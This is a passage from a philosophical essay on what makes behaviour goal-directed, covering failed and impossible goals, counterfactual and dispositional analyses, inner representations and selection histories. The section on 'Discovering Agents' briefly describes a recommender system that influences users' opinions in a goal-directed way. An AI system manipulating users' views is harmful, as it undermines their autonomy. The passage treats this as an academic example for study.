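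Sometimes the object of the goal does not exist. In 1869 astronomers saw a green line in the light of the sun's corona that matched no known element. They attributed it to a new element, which they called coronium, and some chemists later looked for it on Earth. Around 1940 physicists worked out that the line comes from iron atoms that have lost half their electrons. Nobody could have reached coronium by any route, so nobody's behaviour was plastic with respect to finding it. Tugby discusses hopeless searches of this kind and notes a further difficulty for theories that require negative feedback. A feedback system arguably adjusts its behaviour in response to signals from its target, which it cannot do if the target does not exist.

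Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that some signals from the goal are necessary to attain it. We could read this as a condition for reaching a goal, not for having one. Then the search for coronium could be purposeful even though it was bound to fail because coronium does not exist. The search would still fall outside their narrower class of "teleological" behaviour, which is controlled by the remaining distance from the goal, because no chemist was ever at any particular distance from finding coronium.

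A goal can also be impossible. For centuries people tried to use only a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, or to divide any given angle into three equal parts. Mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that both tasks are impossible. These cases are harder than coronium, which might have existed and been found, because nobody could achieve either goal in any possible circumstances. Braithwaite's variancy, the class of sets of conditions that would lead to the goal, is therefore empty for both. This means we can't use it to distinguish the two goals, though the people who pursued them could plainly tell them apart.

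A missile that is scrapped after twenty years in storage has not failed in the ordinary sense, because it was never launched. But if we say that the missile itself had a goal, and not only the flight it might have made, something other than its behaviour must make this true. Nagel's formal analysis handles this case better than a definition based on achieved outcomes, because it requires that a system's parts would compensate if a disturbance occurred. This can be true of parts that nothing has ever disturbed.

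### The cat at the mousehole

The obvious repair is to drop the requirement that the behaviour actually lead to the goal. Scheffler, as Tugby reports, saw that Braithwaite could begin this way. Behaviour would then be directed at an outcome if several different sets of conditions would lead from the behaviour to that outcome, whether or not any of them occurs. The dog's behaviour meets this condition, because the dog would get out if a person opened the door, if the wind blew it open or if the wood gave way.

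Scheffler's second example shows that weakening the definition does not help us identify an animal's goal. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and nothing emerges. We would naturally say that the cat is there to catch a mouse, but it has caught neither a mouse nor a bird, and its crouching is consistent with either goal. There are several sets of conditions in which a mouse comes out and the cat catches it, but there are also several in which a bowl of cream is within the cat's range and the cat, starting from the same crouch, gets to it. Under the weaker definition, the crouching therefore counts as directed at the cream as well as the mouse, and at a bird too if the cat would catch one that landed nearby.

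Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. It extends beyond things the cat likes. If a large dog came in by the door, the window or the cat flap, the cat would run under the sofa. Several sets of conditions therefore lead from the cat crouching at the mousehole to the cat being under the sofa, so the weaker definition implies that it is crouching in order to hide under the sofa.

Success makes this difficulty less obvious. Suppose an experimenter releases mice at different places and speeds, and the cat catches them all. The cat's movements differ from trial to trial but end in the same outcome, which doesn't involve birds or cream. Some ambiguity remains, because each catch also fills the cat's stomach and removes a mouse from the house. But if the cat spends ten nights at an empty hole, the experimenter records only crouching and has no shared outcome to start from.

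### Ignorance and indeterminacy

Tugby imagines that his baby son has sometimes cried at night while his parents were too deeply asleep to respond. The baby might have been crying for milk, for play or for a cuddle, and since nobody came, nothing that happened later settled which he wanted.

One possibility is that the baby wanted milk and nobody knows it, in which case his parents would be ignorant of a fact. Another is that nothing about the baby or his situation made milk, rather than a cuddle, the goal of the crying. The goal would then be indeterminate, and there would be no fact for his parents to discover. Sherlock Holmes's blood group is indeterminate in the same way, because Conan Doyle's stories don't settle it and there is nothing more to Holmes than the stories.

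On a reductive account, having a goal *consists in* a pattern of behaviour, so once we know everything about the behaviour there is nothing left to know about the goal. If all the cat's behaviour fits mouse, bird and cream equally well, the reductionist has no further fact that could make one of them the goal. Mere ignorance of the goal would not threaten the account, just as a gas whose temperature nobody has measured is no objection to the theory that temperature consists in molecular motion. Someone who thinks that directedness is something over and above behaviour can say that one of the three is the goal and we just don't know which. Tugby therefore calls the problem metaphysical as well as epistemic, meaning that it concerns what there is and not only what we can find out.

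A reductionist could accept the indeterminacy and say that the cat has no definite goal. Tugby relies on the intuition that there should be a fact of the matter, and this intuition is stronger in some cases than in others. A woman who searches a drawer for her passport and doesn't find it knows that she was not looking for scissors. We can probably do without a fact about whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or for any small rodent, but it is much harder to accept that there is no fact about whether it is waiting for a mouse or for cream. The cat's goal is meant to explain why it is at the mousehole and not beside the fridge, and the goal of getting cream would not explain that. Saying that the cat has all of these goals doesn't help, since it would make the bad explanation as true as the good one.

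Reductionists cannot settle the question by appealing to the cat's intention to catch a mouse, because they have ruled intentions out of their definition. They have to look for further non-teleological facts about what the system would do in other circumstances, its internal states or its past.

### Goals inherited from earlier successes

The simplest reply that uses the past appeals only to behaviour that has actually occurred. The cat caught nothing tonight, but it has crouched at mouseholes before and caught mice, and so have other cats. On this reply, the goal of tonight's crouching is to catch a mouse because similar attempts have succeeded. Scheffler thought behaviourists could hardly proceed in any other way. As Tugby quotes him, they can ascribe a goal only by observing the conditions under which "similar behavior has taken place in the past".

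The successes do not have to be common. Garson repeats Ruth Millikan's point that the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though any given sperm is extremely unlikely to do so. Millikan was writing about functions, but a reductionist about goals can use the example too. The millions of sperm that never reach an egg could inherit their goal from the very few that do.

This reply would be circular if it used the cat's goal to identify its past successes, because the goal is what we are trying to identify. The reductionist can identify them from the cat's behaviour instead. Suppose that of the cat's last 50 visits to mouseholes, 40 ended with the cat walking away, 6 with a mouse and 4 with a nap. The 6 count as successes because the cat's behaviour was plastic and persistent with respect to catching mice but not with respect to napping. It caught mice that ran left and mice that ran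 right, and it changed direction when they did, but it did nothing to make sure that it fell asleep.

Deciding which earlier attempts are similar is harder. Tonight's crouch at the mousehole looks much like the cat's crouches under the bird table, some of which ended with a bird. The reductionist can answer that location matters more than posture because it has predicted the outcome better, since crouching at mouseholes has led to mice and never to birds. This is a fair answer for a cat with a long record, but it doesn't help with Ehring's bird of prey. That bird has mostly wounded its prey, so if its record determines the goal of its next strike, that goal is to wound.

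The reply also creates a problem for anyone who agrees with Nagel that goal-directedness is a present property of a system. It implies that two cats could be exactly alike now, in body and behaviour, and still have different goals because one grew up catching mice and the other birds. A reductionist could appeal instead to the successes of other systems of the same kind, but then whether a faulty thermostat has a goal would depend on how other thermostats have performed.

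The reply fails for kinds of behaviour that have never succeeded. A defender might say that the search for coronium had a successful precedent in the search for helium. After seeing an unexplained yellow line in the sun's light in 1868, astronomers inferred a new element, helium, which the chemist William Ramsay found on Earth in 1895. But the people looking for coronium were looking for a different element. For them to inherit the right goal, we have to describe Ramsay's success more generally, as finding the element responsible for an unexplained line. Ramsay also found an unreactive gas, and a gas trapped in a uranium mineral, so we could equally describe his success in either of those ways. Each description would give the coronium hunters a different goal, so the difficulty of multiple goals returns.

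Some behaviour doesn't have even a loose precedent. Suppose an engineer builds a single light-seeking machine to a new design and makes its corrections too strong. It overshoots every light anyone shows it, and after a week the engineer takes it apart. No machine of its kind has ever reached a light. Yet it turned towards the light every time, and it is natural to say that it was pursuing the light as much as a better machine would have been. If it was, its goal cannot have come from anything that it or similar machines had achieved.

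## Defining goals by what a system would do

If a mouse came out of the hole, the cat waiting there would chase it. A reductionist can say that this makes a mouse the cat's goal, even if no mouse ever appears. The goal then depends on a counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if circumstances were different. Tugby thinks this approach gives reductionists their best chance of success, and he notes that Andrew Woodfield drew the same lesson from the problem of failure in 1976. Reductionists would need to change little to adopt it, because Sommerhoff's definition of directive correlation already depended on what mismatched responses would lead to, and Nagel used counterfactual language when he discussed the water in the blood. The account stays reductive as long as the counterfactuals contain no words such as "goal" or "intention".

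### The simple analysis

In the version Tugby examines, the crouching cat has the goal of catching a mouse if and only if it would persistently pursue and catch any mouse that came out of the hole. The "if and only if" makes the analysis easy to refute, because a counterexample can be either a cat that has the goal but would not do this or a cat that would do this but does not have the goal.

Philosophers usually evaluate a counterfactual by considering situations that differ from the actual one only as much as its "if" clause requires. We imagine the same cat in the same kitchen, add a mouse, and ask what would happen next. This method handles several kinds of goal failure well. The dog in the cave was trying to get out, because it would have left if someone had opened the door. The baby who cried while his parents slept wanted milk if milk would have quieted him and a cuddle would not.

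Impossible goals are an exception. On the standard theory, a counterfactual is automatically true if its "if" clause is impossible. Thomas Hobbes believed that he had squared the circle, which can't be done with ruler and compass. "If there had been a ruler-and-compass method, Hobbes would have found it" is therefore true, but so is "If there had been a ruler-and-compass method, Hobbes would have taken up the flute". Both are true whatever Hobbes was trying to do, so we can't use them to identify his goal.

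Philosophers have tried to analyse dispositions in the same way. A disposition is a readiness to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus, as a fragile glass is disposed to break when struck. Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* uses the example of a live wire, which is disposed at noon to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. On the simple analysis, this means that if a conductor were to touch the wire at noon, the wire would conduct electricity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a preliminary step, which David Lewis introduced, of translating an everyday word such as "poisonous" into a disposition with a stated stimulus and response. This step is harder for goals, because when we choose the appearance of a mouse as the stimulus for the cat, we have already guessed what the cat is after.

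Critics of the analyses of goals and dispositions produced very similar counterexamples, though Tugby finds that writers on both subjects had overlooked the parallel. Some of the counterexamples about goals appeared at least a decade before the corresponding ones about dispositions.

### Finks

In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described a live wire connected to a machine he called an electro-fink. The machine cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until something touches it, but the simple analysis implies that it is not, because no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Philosophers now use "fink" for anything that removes a disposition at the moment it is tested.

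Tugby's counterpart is a cat whose owner is standing by with salmon. If a mouse appeared, the owner would immediately offer the salmon, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat is waiting to catch a mouse, but it would not catch one if one came. Lowell Nissen raised similar cases against Nagel in 1981. One of his characters has the goal of unlocking a door but would find the lock intimidating and give up. Another has the goal of lifting a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as he tried.

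Finks can also work in reverse. If the wire is dead and the machine would switch the power on at a touch, the simple analysis wrongly implies that the wire is live. Similarly, a cat might doze by the mousehole for the warmth of a hot-water pipe behind the wall. If a mouse came out, the cat would wake up and catch it, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that the cat is lying there in order to catch a mouse.

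In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis amended the analysis to deal with finks. A fink generally works by changing the disposition's causal basis, the intrinsic property that would have caused the response. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. Lewis therefore considered what would happen if the thing kept this property long enough to respond. On his amended analysis, *x* is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* has some intrinsic property *B* at *t* such that, for some later time *t*′, if *x* underwent *s* at *t* and kept *B* until *t*′, then *s* and *x*'s having *B* would together be an "*x*-complete" cause of *r*. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* quotes Lewis's explanation that such a cause includes all the relevant intrinsic properties of *x* but may leave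 out some events outside it.

The amendment handles the live wire case, since current would flow if the wire kept its electrical state while the conductor touched it. It seems to handle the salmon case too, since the cat would have caught the mouse if it had kept its appetite for it. We can treat Nissen's cases in the same way, by supposing that the first man keeps his nerve and the second man's muscle stays sound.

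The man who would give up at the sight of the lock is still an awkward case for the view that goals are dispositions. Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* adapts Sungho Choi's suggestion that nothing intrinsic to a thing can act as a fink for its dispositions. The man's timidity is part of him, whereas the owner with the salmon is outside the cat. If Handfield is right, the man was never disposed to unlock the door. Yet he may well have had the goal of unlocking it, since people often set out to do things they would abandon at the first difficulty.

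The amendment also leaves open which of the cat's properties to hold fixed. If we hold the dozing cat's whole mental state fixed, it sleeps through the mouse's arrival, and we correctly conclude that it was not waiting for a mouse. But a cat that is waiting for a mouse must notice it and start running, which requires its mental state to change. If we hold less fixed, the dozing cat wakes up and catches the mouse, and its ordinary feline wiring seems to qualify as property *B*. We would like to hold fixed whatever makes a mouse the cat's goal, but a reductionist cannot use the notion of a goal to specify what that is.

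### Masks and mimics

Some interference prevents a disposition's effect without changing its causal basis. In 1998 the philosopher Alexander Bird described a pile of uranium that is disposed to undergo a devastating chain reaction when it reaches critical mass. Boron rods in the pile absorb the radiation and prevent the reaction. Since the uranium keeps its intrinsic properties throughout but doesn't react, Lewis's amended analysis implies that it has no such disposition. Bird called the rods an antidote, and other philosophers call such interference a mask.

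Tugby finds a similar case in Ehring's bird of prey, which is trying to kill but usually only wounds. Suppose its prey casts unusual shadows that disorient the bird. The bird keeps its eyesight, strength and appetite, but if prey appeared, the bird would only wound it. The amended analysis therefore implies that killing is not the bird's goal.

A reductionist might reply that we are attributing the disposition to the wrong thing. Lewis observed that when two things respond to each other on meeting, we can attribute a disposition to either of them or to the pair. Similarly, we could say that the uranium is disposed to chain-react but the reactor, which includes the rods, is not, and that the bird itself is disposed to kill. But to find out what the bird itself is disposed to do, we have to imagine it without the shadows, and we then need a reason to treat the shadows as interference rather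 than a normal part of the bird's surroundings.

A mimic produces the response when the disposition is absent. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes a distinctive noise when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam, who is within earshot, can't stand the noise and would tear the dish apart, so the dish would break if struck. Tugby compares this with Scheffler's cat at the mousehole, which would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it is not crouching there to get cream.

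The comparison is helpful but inexact. The styrofoam dish is not disposed to break, and we can exclude it by requiring that the blow itself break the dish, without help from an angry bystander. The cat, however, really is disposed to drink cream, and it would use the same eyes and legs to reach the cream as to catch the mouse. But its crouching has nothing to do with that disposition. The counterfactual describes something the cat is ready to do, not what it is doing now. Even a perfect analysis of dispositions would therefore not be enough to identify the cat's goal.

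Philosophers are still trying to repair Lewis's analysis. *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited* (Gundersen 2017) explains why masks and mimics cause trouble for it and assesses several defenses. *Lewis’ Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) proposes a reformulation and argues that a simple modification of that reformulation deals with masks. If the modification also works for goals, the disoriented bird is no longer a counterexample, but the cat that would also take cream still is.

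### "Unless something prevents it"

Woodfield, though not a system-property theorist himself, suggested a more general way Braithwaite might exclude interference and so answer the obvious counterexamples. On this proposal, behaviour is directed at an outcome if it would have ended in that outcome had there been no obstacles. An obstacle may be something present that gets in the way or something missing that the system needs. The salmon and the shadows are both obstacles in this sense.

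Tugby objects that the reductionist must either list the obstacles or define them. The list would be endless, because a dog, a wet floor or a closed kitchen door could stop the cat just as salmon could. If we instead define an obstacle as anything that would prevent the outcome, the proviso means only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it, which is trivially true of every outcome. For example, a cat on a piano would play a sonata if nothing prevented it, since its paws, its brain and its lack of lessons would all count as obstacles.

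For some machines, we can write a short, informative list of conditions. A thermostat's instructions may include a supply voltage and a warning to keep the device out of direct sunlight. But the manufacturer knew which conditions to list because it had already decided what the thermostat was for. A reductionist needs a list that doesn't depend on such decisions. Listing the most common conditions doesn't solve the problem, because the disoriented bird commonly hunts among shadows.

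Stovall (2024), in *The Teleological Modal Profile and Subjunctive Background of Organic Generation and Growth*, ties the relevant conditions to the organism's kind. Stovall holds that an organism's growth would follow its usual course under any of a variety of influences characteristic of its species. A cactus, for example, would survive a drought that would kill most ferns. Stovall arranges these conditionals in a two-dimensional array and uses it to describe part of what is purposive about ferns and cacti, and about cheetahs and gazelles.

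This approach gives us a principled reason to ignore some circumstances, such as how a fern would fare in a furnace. It helps less with the cat, because chasing mice and drinking cream are both characteristic of cats. Stovall's aim also differs from Nagel's. The array provides a theory of meaning for talk of organisms as having purposes, which philosophers from different traditions can adapt, so it could succeed even if goals don't reduce to anything else.

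A reductionist can fairly point out that biologists and economists also rely on provisos that nobody can spell out in full, as when they say that a population will grow or a price will fall "other things being equal". These generalisations are still useful, and so is the claim that a cat will catch a mouse if nothing gets in its way. But the reductionist set out to say what having a goal consists in, and an account that relies on an unfinished proviso is incomplete.

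### Counting successes

To do without the proviso, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if and only if it would do so "in a suitable proportion" of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. These cases differ in other circumstances, such as whether a falling glass lands on stone or carpet, and a glass can be fragile even if it would sometimes survive. When the proposal is applied to goals, the owner with the salmon affects only a few of the many possible cases in which a mouse appears. The proposal also suits the idea that goal-directedness comes in degrees, because a proportion can be larger or smaller.

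To test this proposal, suppose that the cat would catch the mouse in 70% of cases in which one appears, but would reach the cream in 95% of cases in which someone puts down a bowl. If a suitable proportion is anything over 50%, the crouching cat has both goals. If it is anything over 80%, the cat is crouching only to get cream. No minimum makes catching the mouse its only goal, because any minimum low enough to include 70% also includes 95%. If the goal is instead the outcome with the highest proportion, it is still getting the cream.

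These proportions reflect how hard mice are to catch more than what the cat is doing. A kitten that would catch only 5 of the 100 mice may be trying just as hard. The light-seeking machine that always overshoots would score zero, although each of its turns is towards the light. Counting attempts instead of successes would be circular, because an attempt to catch a mouse is behaviour directed at catching one, which is what we are trying to define. Even if we found a non-circular way to count attempts, the cat might well go after all 100 mice and all 100 bowls of cream, in which case the counts would not distinguish the two goals.

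The analysis also needs a way to choose the cases. A cat will do better in a set of quiet kitchens than in a set where many kitchens have dogs, and there are endlessly many possible kitchens of both kinds. If we choose the set, or the "suitable" proportion, because it gives the answer we expected, the analysis becomes trivial again. Tugby considers Manley and Wasserman's proposal one of the more promising recent ones, but reports that the philosopher Barbara Vetter discussed problems for it in 2011, including another worry about triviality.

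### Changing what an action leads to

All these analyses depend on whether the cat would get a mouse if one were added to the scene. We could instead ask whether the cat would still crouch at the hole if crouching there led to something different. If the hole had never had mice in it, a cat that knew this would probably have waited somewhere else, but if the fridge had never had cream in it, the cat would still have waited at the hole. This test is better because it concerns what the crouching depends on rather than everything the cat is able to get.

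*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) develops a formal test of this kind for identifying agents by experiment. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

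The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left.

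| Chance of ending up on the chosen side (*p*) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (*q*) | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

If the mouse learns about these changes, for instance over repeated trials, and switches sides accordingly, its policy depends on where its choices lead. A further experiment shows whether it wants the cheese or only wants to be in a particular square. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The same method could help distinguish goals that are normally achieved together,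 such as catching a mouse and filling one's stomach. A cat that would keep hunting even if mice had never relieved its hunger is not hunting only for food.

Kenton and colleagues also use the test to distinguish aims from side effects. Suppose designers try to remove a recommender system's incentive to change the user's opinions by having it choose articles to maximise the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than the user's actual clicks. If the model learned from earlier users' clicks, a change in how people react to articles would still change its predictions and therefore the system's choices. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can then interpret the system as influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

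A system can fail and still count as an agent under this definition. Even at its best the mouse misses the cheese in 30% of trials. If the experimenter secretly removes the cheese before one trial, the mouse goes right and finds nothing, but it is still an agent because its policy would have been different if the cheese had usually been on the left. The definition does require that the mouse's choices would make a difference to the outcome in some circumstances, and that the mouse would respond to this. Squaring the circle therefore remains a problem, since no change to the world could make one construction work better than another. A geometer might change methods if somebody gave him a false proof, but the proof would change his beliefs and not what his actions lead to.

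Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies agents and what they value, but they make the stronger assumption that every agent chooses the best available policy in all the circumstances the experimenter might create. This requires competence but not luck, so the slipping mouse can meet the assumption, but a confused one may not. Without the full set of assumptions, the method can still find decisions if the outcome shapes the agent's behaviour and the agent can respond to the changes, but it may also identify decisions where there are none. The proof also assumes that only decisions respond to changes in this way, so it can't show that everything that responds this way is an agent.

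The definition excludes some systems that Nagel would count as goal-directed. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room gets cold, but its rule never changes. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is not an agent by itself. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer adapts. This is a sensible way to explain where a thermostat's goal comes from, but it means giving up Nagel's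 view that goal-directedness is a present property of the system.

The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the model leaves out something an agent values, the method will identify the causes of that thing as the goal instead. An experimenter who records whether the cat catches mice but not how hungry it is might conclude that the cat values catching mice for its own sake. Adding hunger to the model could change that conclusion even though the cat had not changed.

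### What makes the counterfactuals true

Even if we found a counterfactual that was true of all and only the cats waiting for a mouse, we could still ask whether a cat has its goal because the counterfactual is true, or the counterfactual is true because the cat has its goal. The second seems more natural for a live wire, which would conduct electricity because it is live. Martin concluded from his example that conditionals cannot reductively explain dispositions. *Teleological Dispositions* starts from the intuitions that dispositions are somehow directed and that they are somehow connected with conditionals. The counterfactual analysis is meant to explain the directedness by the conditionals, while philosophers who believe in irreducible powers reverse the explanation.

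The case for treating goals as more basic than counterfactuals is that we use goals to explain counterfactuals. If someone asks why the cat would run after a mouse, we can answer that it is hunting. That answer would be empty if hunting just consisted in the fact that the cat would run after a mouse. Molière made fun of such answers in a play where a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

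The reductionist's best reply is that the physical mechanism makes the counterfactuals true, so we don't need an irreducible goal to do so. The cat would chase a mouse because of the state of its eyes, brain and muscles, just as a glass would break because of how its atoms are bonded. Lewis's analysis of dispositions already gives the causal basis this role. On this view, "It is hunting" is a short and informative way to say that the cat is in some such state.

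This reply answers the charge of emptiness, but the same brain also makes it true that the cat would drink cream and hide from a large dog. To identify the goal of the crouching, the reductionist has to point to the part of the mechanism that is keeping the cat at the hole. Suppose this is a circuit that responds to the smell of mice. The cat would leave if the smell faded but stay if the cream in the fridge went sour, so cream is not the goal of the crouching. However, a cloth rubbed on a mouse would keep the cat there just as well, and nothing about the circuit determines whether the cat would then be making a mistake about mice or correctly guarding a smell.

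The thermostat with a candle next to it raises the same difficulty. Two engineers could agree about all its wiring and what it would do in any circumstances, yet disagree about whether the candle had misled it. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* raises a related problem about the growth of organisms. If dispositions explain why an organism develops towards a certain outcome, we still need to know how those dispositions were shaped. For the thermostat, we could ask the designer why the strip is where it is.

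## Defining goals by inner states, selection or self-maintenance

Suppose two identical sheds have the same electric heater, with one thermostat set to 18 degrees and the other to 25. On a very cold night both heaters run continuously, and neither shed gets above 12 degrees. The two systems behave in the same way, but we can tell from the dials that they were falling short of different temperatures. A dial setting is a present, physical state of the system that controls what the heater does, and it stays the same whether or not the shed warms up. It also explains why the first heater would have switched off at 18 degrees on a milder night.

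### Comparing the room with the dial

The philosophers Frederick Adams (1979) and Roger Faber (1986) used such inner states to defend the cybernetic approach. As Tugby describes their view, a goal-directed system must contain an internal representation of its goal state, and this representation determines the goal when the system's behaviour does not. For Adams, the position of a thermostat's dial can represent its target temperature. The thermostat compares the actual temperature with this target and acts to reduce the difference.

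A stored standard helps explain goals whose object doesn't exist. Nissen worried that a missing target can't send a feedback system any signals, but on Adams's version the signals come from a representation of the target. A chemist looking for coronium could compare the light from each sample with the green line that astronomers had seen in the sun's corona. No sample would match, but the chemist would still be searching for coronium because of the description used in the comparison. The view also distinguishes impossible goals from one another, since someone trying to square the circle checks each construction against a different description than someone trying to trisect an angle.

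Representing something does not by itself make it a goal, since a cat at a mousehole may also remember where the cream is. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske's requirement that in purposeful action a thought must control the behaviour. By this standard, the cat is after a mouse if its representation of a mouse keeps it at the hole. The standard excludes a plant that changes colour and so attracts pollinators, because the plant would change colour whether or not any came.

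### What a dial represents

Suppose the factory printed a thermostat's scale crooked, so that when the dial points to 20 the heating keeps the room at 23. If the printed number represents the goal, the goal is 20 degrees and the thermostat fails every day. But the number doesn't affect the heating and matters only to people who read it, whereas Adams needs a representation that belongs to the thermostat itself. If the mechanical setting is the representation, the goal is 23 degrees. But our only reason for saying that the setting represents 23 is that the room settles at that temperature, or would in suitable conditions. The representation was supposed to identify the goal without relying on facts about where the temperature settles.

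Holding a candle near the strip makes the same difficulty worse. The mechanical setting determines how far the strip must bend before the circuit breaks, but not whether the bending represents the temperature of the room or only that of the strip. So we still can't say whether the candle has caused the thermostat to misrepresent the temperature.

Woodfield concluded that talk of representation in such devices is only a metaphor. Tugby sharpens the objection by asking how anything can represent what does not exist. Thoughts can do this because they have intentionality, the property of being about something. But many philosophers think that only minds have intentionality, and intentionality may itself be a teleological notion. Some believers in powers hold that there is a purely physical form of intentionality. If there is not, the account either excludes thermostats or explains one kind of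 directedness in terms of another.

Ehring argued in 1984 that the appeal to representation is circular. A circle could arise, for instance, when we explain the goal of a heating controller that stores two temperatures, 20 degrees as its target and 5 degrees as the trigger for a frost alarm. Both settings influence what the controller does, but only the first represents its goal. If we pick out the first as the one the controller is trying to match, we have used the notion of a goal to say which representation determines the goal.

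A naturalistic theory of representation might remove the circle. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, explains that a representation portrays the world as being a certain way, so some possible situations make it true and others make it false. Teleosemantics tries to explain this with biological functions. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, trace its classical version to Millikan, Neander and Papineau, who based those functions on natural selection. On such a theory, a state of the cat's brain could represent mice because similar states helped the cat's ancestors catch them.

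This reply works only if we can explain functions without mentioning goals. If a function is a contribution to a goal, as Nagel and Boorse held, we would explain goals by representations, representations by functions and functions by goals. This is especially awkward for Adams, who proposed his view of representation as part of a goal-based theory of functions. A reductionist could instead say that a state represents whatever regularly causes it. That works for a fuel gauge but not for a goal, because the room's being at 20 degrees didn't cause the dial to be set to 20. We would have to look at what the setting causes, but on a very cold night neither of the two sheds reaches the temperature on its dial.

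### Designers' intentions

We can settle what a crooked dial was supposed to do by asking the manufacturer. Likewise, if the engineer put the strip in the thermostat to measure room temperature, the thermostat made a mistake when the candle warmed the strip. Intentions can also give a device a purpose it could never achieve. Bauer's example is the launching apparatus for Samuel Langley's flying machine, the Aerodrome. Langley built the apparatus to provide the initial lift, although the laws of physics made this impossible.

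Purposes of this kind come from outside the device. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) contrasts a knife, which gets its purpose from its maker or user, with an organism, which appears to be directed towards its own growth and survival by its own activity. An external purpose raises no difficulty for a knife, because a knife doesn't pursue anything, but a self-steering machine can persistently pursue something its maker never wanted.

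Tugby reports that in 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener thought a machine's goal could differ from what its designer intended, since a complex weapon might turn out to pursue unintended targets flexibly and persistently. Suppose engineers build a missile to hit aircraft, but its sensor responds more strongly to factory chimneys. The missile flies round hills to reach chimneys and corrects its course when the wind blows it aside. If the engineers' intention determines its goal, the missile fails every time it hits a chimney instead of an aircraft. The air force would have good reason to describe it this way when seeking a refund, but someone living near a factory could better predict where the missile will go by assuming that its goal is to hit chimneys.

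We can accept both descriptions if we distinguish the goal people have for the missile from the goal the missile pursues. Designers' intentions then explain only the goal people have for it. They also can't complete a reductive account, which must explain goals without appealing to intentions, and they can't explain the goals of cats, which have no designer.

### Behaviour that occurs because of its consequences

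Wright wanted to explain purposes without requiring a mind. His 1973 definition, which Tugby quotes, says that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976) he treated goals similarly. An animal does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs because of that tendency. Philosophers call this kind of causal history a consequence-etiology.

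Wright's definition identifies the cat's goal better than a simple counterfactual about what the cat would do if cream appeared. The cat crouches at the mousehole because doing so tends to lead to mice. It would also go to a bowl of cream, but crouching at the hole doesn't tend to produce cream, so the cat isn't crouching to get cream. The cat can still have the goal of catching a mouse if it fails tonight, since the definition requires only a tendency to succeed. However, on this definition a light-seeking machine that always overshoots has no goal, and neither does a search for something that doesn't exist, because neither tends to succeed.

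Boorse objected that a thing can persist because of its effects without having any purpose. In his 1976 example, a scientist notices that a hose is leaking chlorine, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The leak continues because it releases gas, and the leak causes that release. Wright's conditions therefore seem to make releasing gas the function of the leak. *Function attributions and functional explanations* objects instead that attributing a function to an object doesn't explain how the object came to be there. On its account, the object's having the effect helps to explain why it does what it does to achieve that effect.

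### Failure measured against past success

Selected-effects accounts, such as those of Millikan, Neander and Garson, avoid Boorse's counterexample by requiring a history of selection. These are theories of function, but we can use them to identify a goal by asking what the mechanism behind a behaviour was selected for.

The mechanism that makes trout snap at small moving objects exists because it brought earlier trout food, so a trout that takes an artificial fly has failed, even though it reached the thing it was chasing. Ehring's bird of prey has usually only wounded its prey throughout its life, but killing is still its goal if its ancestors' way of striking survived in the population because it killed. Some selectionists extend the idea to learning, in which past successes select among an individual's habits. Training a neural network may be a similar process.

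Failing to reach a goal is not always a malfunction. If a healthy falcon loses a vole in long grass, a selected-effects theorist can say that its hunting mechanism was working properly but lacked the conditions in which such mechanisms succeeded in the past. The mechanism would be malfunctioning if, for example, damage to the falcon's eyes prevented it from following a vole in good light. Past success provides the standard in both cases.

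The history of selection may not identify a single goal. Snapping at insects brought earlier trout food, nourished them, kept them alive and helped them leave offspring. All these effects help explain why the mechanism spread. A trout that catches an insect but is too ill to digest it has succeeded if the goal is to get food, but failed if the goal is survival.

Bauer raises a deeper doubt about whether selection provides a standard at all. Some lineages survive and others die out, but it isn't obvious that the survivors have met a standard. The psychologist William James thought survival becomes a standard only when an onlooker treats it as one, since the organs themselves are indifferent to it. Moreover, human standards influence what people do, whereas the supposed standard of selection seems to play no part in whether a lineage dies out. Bauer raises the doubt to answer it with a realist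 theory of natural norms.

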